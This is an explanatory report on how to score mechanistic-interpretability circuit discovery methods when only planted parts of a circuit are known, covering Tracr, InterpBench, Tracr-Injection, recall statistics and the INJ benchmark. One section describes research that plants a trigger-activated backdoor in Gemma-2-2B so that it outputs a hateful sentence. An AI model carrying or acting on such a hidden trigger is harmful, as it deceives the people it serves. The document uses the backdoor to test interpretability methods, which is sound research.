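# Scoring circuit discovery when only part of the true circuit is known

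## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to know only part of one?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. In language models, they often look for circuits. A circuit is the set of components, with their connections, that carries out one behaviour of a model, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Circuit discovery methods search for this set by ranking the model's components or selecting some of them as members of the circuit.

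To test whether such a method works, researchers need an answer key, a list of the components that count as correct. Nobody has a complete list for a behaviour that a large model learned during its own training. Researchers can get a partial list by planting a mechanism, which means making certain components of a pretrained model responsible for a behaviour. They then know the role of those components in advance, but the rest of the circuit stays unknown. If a method selects components beyond the planted ones, researchers can't tell from the partial list whether the extra components are correct.

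### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), which transforms the information at each position separately. The heads and MLP add their outputs to the vector instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as an equation in which, apart from some rescaling, the vector after any layer equals the initial token embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs up to that point. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final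 vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Because the outputs simply add up, it is easy to draw the model as a graph. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, take the heads and MLP layers as nodes and draw an edge from each node to every later node whose input includes its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards and a favourite of circuit researchers, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer. That makes 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, or 156 nodes. The edges are far more numerous: Hanna and colleagues give 32,491. (One gets this number by adding the embeddings and the final output as nodes, and by counting the three inputs of each head, its query, key and value, as separate endpoints.)

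Other units are possible. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looks for circuits among heads and whole MLP layers, and then again among the individual neurons inside the MLP layers. Each model in that study has between 229,376 and 350,208 of these neurons. From here on, a component is any unit a method may select, whether a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or an edge. The choice of unit affects scores because every score is a ratio of component counts, and those counts change with the unit.

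### How researchers look for a circuit

The basic tool is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt. The choice matters because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as if it were a constant offset. Setting that output to zero can therefore break things unrelated to the behaviour under study. An average taken over well-chosen prompts keeps the constant part and removes what varies from prompt to prompt.

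Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the workflow that most circuit studies had followed until then. Researchers first pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a number that measures it. Then they choose the units. Then they run a long series of ablations to remove as many unnecessary components and connections as they can. Circuit discovery methods automate the last step, and they do it in a few different ways:

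- Activation patching runs the model on a prompt, swaps in one component's output from a contrasting prompt, and scores the component by how far the model's answer moves.
- ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose ablation changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids a separate run for every edge by multiplying the difference between an edge's two values by a gradient, which gives an estimate of the patching effect for all edges at once.
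- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be near zero even where the full swap would have a large effect.
- Learned masks attach an adjustable weight to every component and train these weights so that the model keeps its behaviour with as few components as possible switched on.

Several of these methods produce a ranking, and the experimenter has to choose a cutoff. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) sorts the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top *k*, with results for every value of *k*. The number of recovered components is therefore often the experimenter's choice, and it is weak evidence of the circuit's true size.

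### An example: indirect object identification

The behaviour most often used as a test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured GPT-2 small's performance on this task by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

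They then traced the behaviour back from the output. Three heads in late layers, the Name Mover heads, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy that name into the prediction. They copy Mary rather than John because four S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) lower their attention to John. The S-Inhibition heads depend on Duplicate Token heads, which detect that "John" has appeared before, and on Induction heads, which produce the same signal by a different route, using Previous Token heads. Negative Name Mover heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

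Wang and colleagues found the last class unexpectedly, when they ablated all the Name Mover heads together and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and Wang and colleagues selected eight of these and called them Backup Name Mover heads. These heads do not normally do the copying, so someone who ablates one component at a time has little reason to notice them.

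The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. With all the other heads ablated, it reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. It is one of the most carefully worked-out circuits in any language model, but it is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers in place and did not study their role. In an initial check, the model could still do the task after they ablated any single MLP layer except the first, but not after they ablated every MLP layer after the first. Some of those layers probably belong in the circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested the heads by removing the same ones from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the two. The results stayed close for random choices of heads, but a search for the worst choices found sets for which the logit differences differed by up to 3.09, so something outside the 26 heads must also contribute.

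### Scoring against a complete key

If we knew the complete circuit, scoring would be an ordinary classification problem. Conmy and colleagues treat it as one, in which each edge is either in the circuit or not, and the method either recovers it or not. Let *N* be the number of components in the model, *T* the true circuit, and *S* the set of components the method recovers. Every component falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is in *T* and whether it is in *S*.

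| | In the circuit (*T*) | Not in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered (*S*) | Hit | False alarm |
| Not recovered | Miss | Correct omission |

Recall is the share of the true circuit *T* that the method recovers, which is hits divided by hits plus misses, or |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|. Precision is the share of the recovered components *S* that belong to the true circuit, which is hits divided by hits plus false alarms, or |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S*|. (The bars denote the number of components in a set, and *S* ∩ *T* is the overlap of the two sets.) Both measures are needed because a method could get perfect recall by returning all 156 nodes of GPT-2 small, and we would learn nothing about which of them form the circuit. Returning a single Name Mover head would give perfect precision on IOI but miss nearly all of the circuit.

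Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, took the 15 top-ranked nodes from each of six methods on IOI and compared them with a list of 15 heads from the published circuit. Three gradient-attribution methods found nine or ten of the 15, a recall of 0.60 to 0.67. Precision against this list is the same, because both lists have 15 entries. But the list may not be the whole circuit, since it is shorter than the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues and has no MLP layers. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, call hand-found circuits an "imperfect reference standard", which the field uses for lack of true ones. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S^3martCirc*, still test their new method partly by whether it recovers circuits from earlier work.

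In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write that they could compute precision and recall if they knew the true circuit. They do not know it for the realistic models in the benchmark, so they rely on faithfulness, which measures how well the recovered circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. To have at least one case where they knew every edge, they trained a separate model to carry out IOI using a circuit they chose.

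### Scoring against part of the key

Planting a mechanism in a pretrained model (the host model) gives an intermediate case. The experimenters know for certain that the planted components, *K*, take part in the behaviour. *K* is a subset of *T*, and usually there is no reason to think it is all of *T*. The planted components take their input from a residual stream to which the host's earlier heads and MLP layers have already added their outputs, and the host's later layers may process the planted components' outputs before they reach the prediction. Any of these host components may also belong to the circuit for the planted behaviour, but the experimenters did not choose them and may not know which ones do.

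All the components outside *K* are unlabelled, which means that nobody has established whether they belong to the circuit, not that they are wrong. The partial key contains only positives, with no known negatives (components that somebody has shown to lie outside the circuit).

Suppose the host model is GPT-2 small and the units are its heads and MLP layers, so *N* = 156. Experimenters have planted 10 components, and a circuit discovery method recovers 30, of which 8 are planted. The counts of planted and recovered components are invented but plausible. They give the following table of hits and errors.

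| | Planted (*K*) | Unlabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered (*S*) | 8 recovered planted parts | 22, a mix of hits and false alarms | 30 |
| Not recovered | 2 missed planted parts | 124, a mix of misses and correct omissions | 126 |
| Total | 10 | 146 | 156 |

The left-hand column reads as before, with 8 hits and 2 circuit components that the method missed. Each cell in the right-hand column combines two cells of the complete table. Some of the 22 may be host components that the planted behaviour uses, and these should count as hits, while the others are false alarms. The 124 may likewise include circuit components that the method missed.

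So anyone with the partial key can read off every count in the table and compute the recall on planted parts, which is the share of *K* that the method recovers. They cannot tell how many of the 22 belong to the circuit, or how many of the 124 do. Precision depends on the first of these numbers. Recall on the whole circuit depends on both, and so does the size of the circuit, which is 10 plus the two unknowns. The false-positive rate, the share of non-circuit components that a method wrongly recovers, also depends on both, so they cannot draw the curves that Conmy and colleagues use to compare methods.

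Statisticians call data like this positive-unlabelled, meaning that a few positive cases have been confirmed and the rest have never been checked. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, point out that many standard measures of a classifier cannot be calculated exactly on such data. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) shows the effect of counting every unlabelled example as negative. Its toy data set has eight examples, of which three are labelled positive and five are unlabelled, but one of the five is actually positive. If a classifier identifies this hidden positive, it is counted as a false positive, so the classifier's measured performance gets worse as it finds more hidden positives.

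In the running example, all 22 unlabelled components in *S* would count as errors under the shortcut. A better estimate requires information that is not in the table. For example, the method in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) needs an estimate of the share of positives among the unlabelled cases, and it assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. That assumption may not hold when experimenters plant a mechanism, because they choose its location.

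## How are known parts planted in a pretrained model?

Experimenters who plant a mechanism in a pretrained model borrow most of their tools from researchers who build small models around a chosen circuit. Those researchers know every part of the true circuit, but the step that gives them this complete knowledge is the hardest to apply to a model that already does other things.

### Models with a complete answer key

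*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation on one token at a time, such as checking whether it is an "x", becomes an MLP layer, and an operation that gathers values from other positions becomes an attention head.

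The compiler represents the program as a graph of variables and lists the values each variable can take. It translates each operation into an MLP or attention block and assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable. Finally, it fills in the weight matrices.

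One compiled model computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction. One MLP layer computes whether the token is "x", and one attention head averages that value over the positions so far. The standard layout also requires an attention layer before that MLP layer and another MLP layer after that head, but both do nothing. The true circuit is therefore fully known, with two components in it and two outside it, so anyone can compute precision.

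A compiled transformer looks very little like a trained one. It lacks layer normalisation (a rescaling step in ordinary transformers), and most of its weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. A discovery method might do well on such a model for reasons that would not help it on other models. Gupta and colleagues therefore use the compiled model as a specification and train an ordinary small transformer to match it. Their benchmark has 86 of these transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Most have more attention heads than the program requires, so some heads are outside the circuit.

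The training method builds on interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. An interchange intervention runs a model on one input (the base) but replaces an internal value with the one it would have on another input (the source). The experimenters first pair each variable of the program with a component of the network, then make the same replacement in both and train the network to match the program's output. If the loss reaches zero, the paired components respond to these replacements exactly as the program's variables do.

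But this training never swaps the outputs of the unpaired components. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the gap with a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. The circuit node outputs 3*x* + 2, another node outputs *x*, and the third outputs −*x*. Their sum is always right, even after the circuit node is swapped, because the other two cancel. Yet if the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, swapping the node that outputs *x* changes the answer from 5 to 8. A discovery method that reported this node would be correct about the network but would be scored as wrong, because the key leaves the node out.

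Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes this gap. For each pair of a base and a source input, it goes through three updates:

1. Pick a variable of the program at random, swap it and its paired component from base to source, and train the network to match the program's output.
2. Pick an unpaired component at random, swap its output from base to source, and train the network to give the correct answer for the base anyway. This is the strictness loss.
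3. Run the network on the base without any swap, and train it to give the correct answer.

For the 16 main Tracr-based models, Gupta and colleagues kept training until the networks passed both kinds of swap 100% of the time on validation data. In the finished models, swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the answer; the component with the largest effect changed it in 9% of cases. When they trained without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often had large effects.

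Because the full circuit was known, Gupta and colleagues could score five discovery methods by how well each ranked circuit edges above all other edges. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, and plain EAP did worst. ACDC also clearly beat learned masks on nodes, although an earlier comparison by Conmy and colleagues, mostly on circuits found by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. Gradients in Gupta and colleagues' models were very small, possibly because the models had been trained to perfect scores. This may have hurt the methods that depend on gradients, so the way a circuit is planted can favour some discovery methods over others.

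The answer key is complete only for whole heads and MLP layers, and only under swaps between task inputs. It does not specify which of a head's query, key and value inputs the circuit uses. The strictness loss makes components outside the circuit irrelevant to *differences* between task inputs, but they may still contribute a constant. Gupta and colleagues also tested replacing component outputs with zero. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, doing this to the median outside component changed the answer in 75% of cases. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

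Backup components are another possible leak. In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider two spare heads that both duplicate a circuit head. If training swaps only one spare head at a time, the other can still supply the right value, and a later MLP layer can learn to discard the value that disagrees. They therefore swap a random set of the unpaired components together, half of them on average. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 models they added after their main evaluation.

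### Why strictness is hard to impose on a pretrained model

An InterpBench model performs one small task, so its spare components can be inactive without affecting its performance. A pretrained model uses its components to process ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues also ran their swap test on GPT-2 small, using 10,000 IOI prompts. Swapping a component of the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, though some outside components had a larger effect than some inside ones. These averages exclude the first MLP layer, where swapping changed the answer 99.9% of the time, because Wang and colleagues had not studied it.

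Suppose an experimenter wants to plant a new mechanism in such a model and applies the strictness loss to that first MLP layer. The layer's output goes into the residual stream at every token, where every later component can read it. Training could make this output the same for all task prompts, but the layer would then have to treat the same words differently in other text. Training could instead make later components ignore the layer on task prompts only, but something in the model would have to detect a task prompt and suppress the layer's influence, and that mechanism would arguably belong to the circuit too. The remaining option is to include the layer in the circuit from the start, which requires the experimenter to specify what it computes.

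The losses also conflict. Anders and Garriga-Alonso observe that even in small models, the ordinary task loss favors using the whole network, while the strictness loss favors not relying on components outside the planted circuit. A pretrained model needs a further loss to preserve its other abilities, and that loss works against changing the components that the strictness loss would suppress. A pretrained model also has far more of these components. GPT-2-large has 756 nodes (36 layers, each with 20 heads and an MLP), and the experimenter would have to test them in combinations because some can act as backups for others.

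Strict planting may still be possible. Geiger and colleagues applied the original, non-strict training to BERT, a pretrained language model, but only while fine-tuning it for a single task, labelling the relation between two sentences. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained small transformers in which several known circuits share an MLP layer, which is a step towards a model with many abilities. Both experiments are still far from a general language model with a complete key for one behaviour.

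### Tracr-Injection

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) start with the pretrained GPT-2-large and train it so that its residual stream carries the variables of a compiled program. They do not assign those variables to particular heads or MLP layers.

The procedure begins with a Tracr model for the chosen task. Let *k* be its number of layers. Both models process the same prompt, and a learned linear map translates GPT-2-large's residual stream after layer *i* into the much smaller residual stream of the compiled model after layer *i*. GPT-2-large and the map then train together on the sum of three losses, with equal weights:

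- The task loss is the usual cross-entropy on the correct answer.
- The algorithm loss compares the translated vector with the compiled one at each layer up to *k*. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they point the same way.
- The preservation loss is the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, between the next-token predictions of the trained model and those of the original on ordinary web text.

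With these losses alone, GPT-2-large could carry the program's variables in its residual stream and compute its answer from something else. To discourage this, Vergara-Browne and Soto intervene after layer *k* during training. They split each residual vector *h* into a part *Ph* that lies in the subspace the linear map reads, and a remainder *h* − *Ph* at right angles to it. They keep the first part and replace the remainder with that of another example in the same training batch:

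*h*′ = *Ph* + roll(*h* − *Ph*)

Here "roll" shifts the remainders along the batch by one or more places, so that each example receives another example's remainder. The layers after *k* then get correct information about the prompt only through the planted subspace. The remainder still looks like a normal activation, but it comes from a different prompt.

This resembles SIIT's strictness loss, which also swaps in activations from another input and trains the model to still answer correctly. But SIIT swaps *components* outside the circuit, while Tracr-Injection swaps *directions* outside the subspace, and at only one depth. Before layer *k*, any component can contribute, using any direction.

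Vergara-Browne and Soto planted three algorithms in separate copies of the model. One recognizes the Shuffle-Dyck language by checking whether each type of bracket balances separately, so it accepts "[(])". Another counts the x's in a string of x's and y's, and the last adds two numbers. For comparison, they fine-tuned further copies with the task and preservation losses but without the algorithm loss or the swap. The original model's accuracy on the tasks was 0.0% to 0.1%. The table gives the accuracy after training, on examples like the training data and on more unusual ones.

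| Task and test data | Can the compiled program do it? | Tracr-Injection | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, like the training data | Yes | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Brackets, last one removed | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, three times as long | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets, one new type | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting, like the training data | Yes | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Counting, only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
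| Counting, z's in place of y's | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Counting, three times as long | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Addition, like the training data | Yes | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Addition, carrying through every digit | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition, four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition, decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The planting works on familiar examples, and the host seems to keep its language ability. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original 58.8%. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

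The results on unusual examples are more worrying. The compiled counting program ignores everything that is not an x, so replacing the y's with z's should make no difference, but the trained model's accuracy falls from 99.2% to 4.6%. The model therefore does not fully implement the program, whatever it does on ordinary counting prompts. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that it does not represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data. The bracket model does much better, but it also succeeds where the compiled program would fail, for example on a bracket type that the program has no variables for. Either the model has learned something beyond the program, or the answers to many of those test strings do not depend on the new brackets. In either case, high accuracy on those strings is not evidence that the model follows the program.

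Any answer key from such a model therefore holds only for prompts like those in training, including the contrasting prompts used in activation patching. Someone who patched between a prompt with y's and one with z's would be studying behaviour that nobody planted.

### Does the model use the planted variables?

A linear map can sometimes read information that a model carries but never uses. To check for this, Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the residual stream at the last aligned layer of the bracket model, either in the directions where the map finds the answer or in the same number of random directions. Noise in the answer directions did more damage at every noise level. They call this partial evidence that the model uses those directions causally, which seems a fair description. They report the test only for brackets.

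The noise test mostly checks the end of the algorithm. The bracket program has dozens of variables, such as the number of opening round brackets so far, and it computes its answer from them in stages. On the prompt "Are parentheses here correctly matched? [(]). Answer:", the map correctly decodes that count as 0 before the "(" and 1 from there on. But the noise test would give the same result if the model computed the answer another way, wrote it into the right directions, and stored the bracket counts without using them. The swap during training doesn't rule this out either, because it happens only after layer *k*, when the model may already have computed the answer.

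Interchange interventions would be a better check. They would change the decoded bracket count in the host to its value on another prompt, make the same change in the compiled program, and compare the two answers. Vergara-Browne and Soto do not report this check, but they suggest distilling the causal structure of the compiled model in future work, citing Geiger and colleagues.

### From variables to a list of components

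Tracr-Injection establishes that, on familiar prompts, a given variable can be read from a given subspace after a given layer. It does not show which components write the variable there or which later ones read it, so the planted set *K* is still empty if it is counted in components.

One can narrow it down, since the residual stream is a running sum. Let *h*ᵢ be the residual vector after layer *i* and *W* the learned linear map. Apart from the host's own rescaling steps, the change in the translated vector across one layer is

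*W h*ᵢ − *W h*ᵢ₋₁ = the sum of *W* × (output) over the 20 heads and the MLP layer in layer *i*.

If the compiled program first sets a variable in layer 3, and the map finds no trace of it in the host after layer 2, then one or more of the 21 components in the host's layer 3 must have written it. Any of them could have done so, because the algorithm loss depends only on the total of what they write. The program may use a single attention head, while the host uses five heads and the MLP layer, or has one head overshoot and another correct it.

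To get a list, an experimenter could compute each term in the sum and keep the components that supply most of the variable. Swapping each one's output with its output on another prompt would then show whether the decoded variable and the final answer change as the program predicts. To find the readers, one would swap the variable's value on its way into each later component separately. Nothing here is exotic, but the list would depend on several assumptions:

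- The host's later components read the variable in roughly the directions that the map reads. The map learned to match the compiled model, and nothing ties it to the weights with which later heads read the residual stream.
- The cutoff for "most of the variable" is sensible. A low cutoff adds components that barely matter, and a high one drops those that matter jointly.
- No backup component takes over during the swaps and makes a real writer look unimportant.

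Even if all of this holds, the list is partial, because host components before the writers and after layer *k* may also belong to the circuit.

Making an answer key by measuring contributions and swapping outputs is also circular, because circuit discovery methods do the same things. A key made by activation patching will tend to match the results of activation patching, including where both are wrong. Much of the value of the key in a Tracr or InterpBench model is that the experimenters fix it before any search begins.

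They could recover this advantage in a pretrained model by choosing the components first and letting training change only those. The INJ benchmark plants pieces of text in chosen weights this way, but it tests methods for locating memorised text, not for finding circuits.

### Has anyone scored circuit discovery on a model like this?

Vergara-Browne and Soto propose their method for benchmarking circuit discovery but don't run such a benchmark. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have scored a discovery method on a Tracr-injected model. Newer work still relies on answer keys found by hand, like the IOI list that Seth and colleagues used in July 2026.

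The closest test so far plants a backdoor instead of a program. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, trained Gemma-2-2B to answer ordinary instructions normally but repeat a hateful sentence whenever a trigger tag precedes the prompt. They froze the model's own weights and trained small add-ons called adapters on 63 weight matrices in nine of its layers. Each adapter has 64 units (latents), at most eight of which are active at any token. The components in this experiment are the 4,032 latents across all the adapters.

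To plant the backdoor in a known place, they let the triggered examples update only the first few latents of each adapter, while ordinary examples updated all of them. They then ran their own discovery method, which ranks the latents and selects the fewest top-ranked ones that pass two tests. Ablating these latents must remove the backdoor completely, and keeping only these latents must preserve it.

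When eight latents per adapter (504 in all) were reserved for the backdoor, a median of 98% of the recovered circuit lay in the reserved latents, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. The three training runs ranged from 57% to 100%. The median was 80% with four reserved latents per adapter and about 40% with two or one, still far above chance. In control models without reserved latents, 11% of the recovered circuit fell in the same places, so the method has no built-in preference for them.

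This is good evidence that the method searches the right area, but the reserved region is a different kind of answer key from a set of planted parts. In the running example, all 10 planted components belong to the circuit, which may extend beyond them. Here the reserved region is meant to contain a circuit, and many of its 504 latents may do nothing for the backdoor. The median recovered circuit had 50 latents, so it could cover at most a tenth of the region, and the other nine tenths should not count as misses.

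There is also no single correct circuit inside the region. Ablating the region removed the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts in every model. Keeping the whole region and nothing else in the adapters preserved the backdoor in only two of 11 models, but smaller sets drawn from the region were enough in all 11. Some reserved latents evidently suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapters are off. Masiak and colleagues infer that there are several equivalent circuits, some of which include latents from outside the region. Their search also covered only the adapters. Gemma's own heads and MLP layers stayed in place throughout, so any that the backdoor depends on are in neither the key nor the recovered circuit.

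## What does recall on the planted parts measure?

In the running example, the method recovers 8 of the 10 planted components, so its recall on the planted parts, |*S* ∩ *K*| / |*K*|, is 0.8. This doesn't measure how much of the rest of the circuit the method recovers.

Recall also means little without the number of components selected, since selecting all 156 nodes would give a recall of 1. Experimenters therefore need to fix the number of components a method may select (the budget) and report recall at that budget. Here, recall is 0.8 at a budget of 30.

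If a method ranks the components, one can compute recall at every budget from 1 to 156 and plot it as a curve. The curve never falls, because a longer list keeps all the earlier hits, and it always ends at 1. A good method gets close to 1 at a small budget. The curves of two methods can cross, so which method has higher recall may depend on the budget. A method like ACDC returns one set of components for each threshold, so it has to run at several thresholds to give more than one point.

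When the budget equals the number of planted parts, recall is also the planted share of the selection. Suppose there are 10 planted parts. If a method selects 10 components and 7 of them are planted, both numbers are 7/10. If it selects 30 and 8 are planted, recall is 8/10, but the planted share is 8/30, or 27%, and could not have exceeded 10/30. The planted share equals precision only if the planted parts are the whole circuit.

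### Correcting for chance

A method that picks |*S*| components at random finds each planted part with probability |*S*| / *N*. In the example this is 30/156, or 0.19, so random picking would find about two of the ten parts. Dividing the actual recall by this chance level gives the enrichment:

enrichment = (|*S* ∩ *K*| / |*K*|) ÷ (|*S*| / *N*) = 0.8 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 4.2

Chemists use the same ratio to judge computer searches for drug candidates. *Structure-Based Virtual Screening* explains that the ratio's maximum depends on the budget. In this report's notation, the maximum is *N* divided by the larger of |*S*| and |*K*|. That is 5.2 in the example, so 4.2 is a good result. With a budget of 10, the maximum would be 15.6 and 4.2 would be mediocre.

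Enrichments from plantings of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. With eight reserved latents per adapter, Masiak and colleagues found that a median of 98% of the recovered circuit was inside the reserved region, which is 7.8 times chance. With one reserved latent per adapter, the median fell to 42%, but the enrichment rose to 27 times chance because the chance level had fallen to 1.6%. Anyone who reports an enrichment should also give the recall and the chance level.

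To find out whether luck alone could explain a result, one can use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a finite set without putting anything back. The probability of exactly *x* hits is

C(|*K*|, *x*) × C(*N* − |*K*|, |*S*| − *x*) ÷ C(*N*, |*S*|)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Adding up the terms for 8, 9 and 10 hits gives about 0.00003, so random picking would do this well roughly once in 37,000 tries. But the test is easy to pass. Five hits out of ten would give a probability of 0.02, below the usual cutoff of 0.05, even though the method would have missed half of what the experimenters planted.

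Some published results fail this comparison. In the IOI test by Seth and colleagues, ACDC's 15 top-ranked components included 2 of the 15 listed heads, a recall of 0.13. Picking 15 components at random would find about 1.5 of the listed heads.

Random picking from the whole model is also a weak baseline. Suppose all ten planted parts are in the last four layers of GPT-2 small, which have 52 nodes, and a method selects 30 nodes from those layers because it always favours late layers. Picking 30 of those 52 at random would give an average recall of 0.58. Against that baseline, the enrichment is only 1.4. A fairer random baseline draws the same number of components from each layer, and of each type, as the method did. Experimenters can also run the method on an unplanted copy of the host, as Masiak and colleagues did with their unrouted models.

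### How uncertain is a recall of 0.8?

Ten parts are a small sample. If each part were an independent trial with the same chance of being found, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for 8 out of 10 would run from about 0.49 to 0.94. So a method that finds half of all planted parts and one that finds nearly all of them could both plausibly score 8 out of 10.

Even this wide interval is too narrow, because the parts of one planting are not independent. The experimenters trained them together for one behaviour, and some may pass information to others. If the test prompts do not vary the information passing through a chain of three heads, a method that compares prompts will tend to miss all three. All ten parts also share the same prompts, cutoff and host.

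Survey statisticians treat *n* observations from one group, with an average correlation of ρ, as carrying about as much information about the mean as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten parts with a correlation of 0.5 would count as about 1.8 independent observations. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for planted circuits, but under this formula, adding parts to one planting helps much less than planting again somewhere else.

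The remedy is to treat each planting as one observation. Experimenters plant the mechanism many times, in different places and with different training seeds, then compute the recall for each planting and average the results. The spread between plantings gives the standard error, which can be large. In Masiak and colleagues' three training runs, the share of the recovered circuit inside the region ranged from 36% to 96% with four reserved latents per adapter, and from 16% to 62% with two. Three runs are too few to estimate the average precisely, although the share was well above chance in every run.

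The choice of prompts adds more variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that EAP-IG recovers significantly different circuits when researchers draw a new set of prompts from the same source, and it proposes a variant that is at least as stable at each edge budget. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces part of the problem to the model. In GPT-2 small, a component's importance varies from prompt to prompt even when researchers compute its effect exactly. Averaging over a finite set of prompts and then applying a cutoff turns small changes in the scores into different circuits. A careful experiment would therefore also draw new prompts several times for each planting.

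### The INJ benchmark

The largest experiment of this kind is about stored text, not circuits. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted sentences in neurons of language models and measured how many of those neurons each of five methods found. The models are now old, but the design is still a good example of how to measure recall.

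The sentences are 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. (GPT-2 small also has 156 nodes, by coincidence.) All the models learned from text collected before 2021, so they could not have memorised these definitions.

An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, from the residual stream. Each neuron has a weight vector *v*, and the layer outputs the sum *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … over all its neurons. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model, chose a random 1% or 0.1% of these weight vectors across all layers, and froze everything else. They then trained the chosen vectors on that sentence until the loss fell below 0.05, which means the model gave each correct next token a probability of about 95% on average. The planted parts are the neurons whose vectors they trained.

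This gives 156 plantings for each model and injection ratio. In GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 neurons, each planting includes about 369 neurons at the higher ratio and 37 at the lower one.

The five methods all give each neuron a score:

- Activations uses the neurons' activations from a single run of the model.
- Integrated gradients (IG) raises a layer's activations gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up the gradients of the correct token's probability.
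- Zero-Out sets one neuron at a time to zero and measures the damage.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete, which Chang and colleagues adapted from methods for shrinking networks, train a mask over all neurons.

Three of these ideas also appear in circuit discovery, as ablation of single components, gradient attribution and learned masks. But remembering one sentence is a different behaviour from carrying out a task like IOI, so a good score here is only indirect evidence that a method would find a circuit.

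In their main results, Chang and colleagues select the top *k*% of neurons in every layer. The tables below give recall for their other selection method, the top *k*% across the whole model, which matches how they sampled the planted neurons. Each cell lists recall in percent at three budgets. At the first budget, a method selects as many neurons as were planted.

Random picking has a recall equal to the budget.

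With 0.1% of neurons planted, the budgets are 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%:

| Model | Hard Concrete | Slimming | Zero-Out | IG | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 51.2 / 77.4 / 96.4 | 62.7 / 87.0 / 95.4 | 57.4 / 81.7 / 91.9 | 36.0 / 55.0 / 75.5 | 9.0 / 12.9 / 23.4 |
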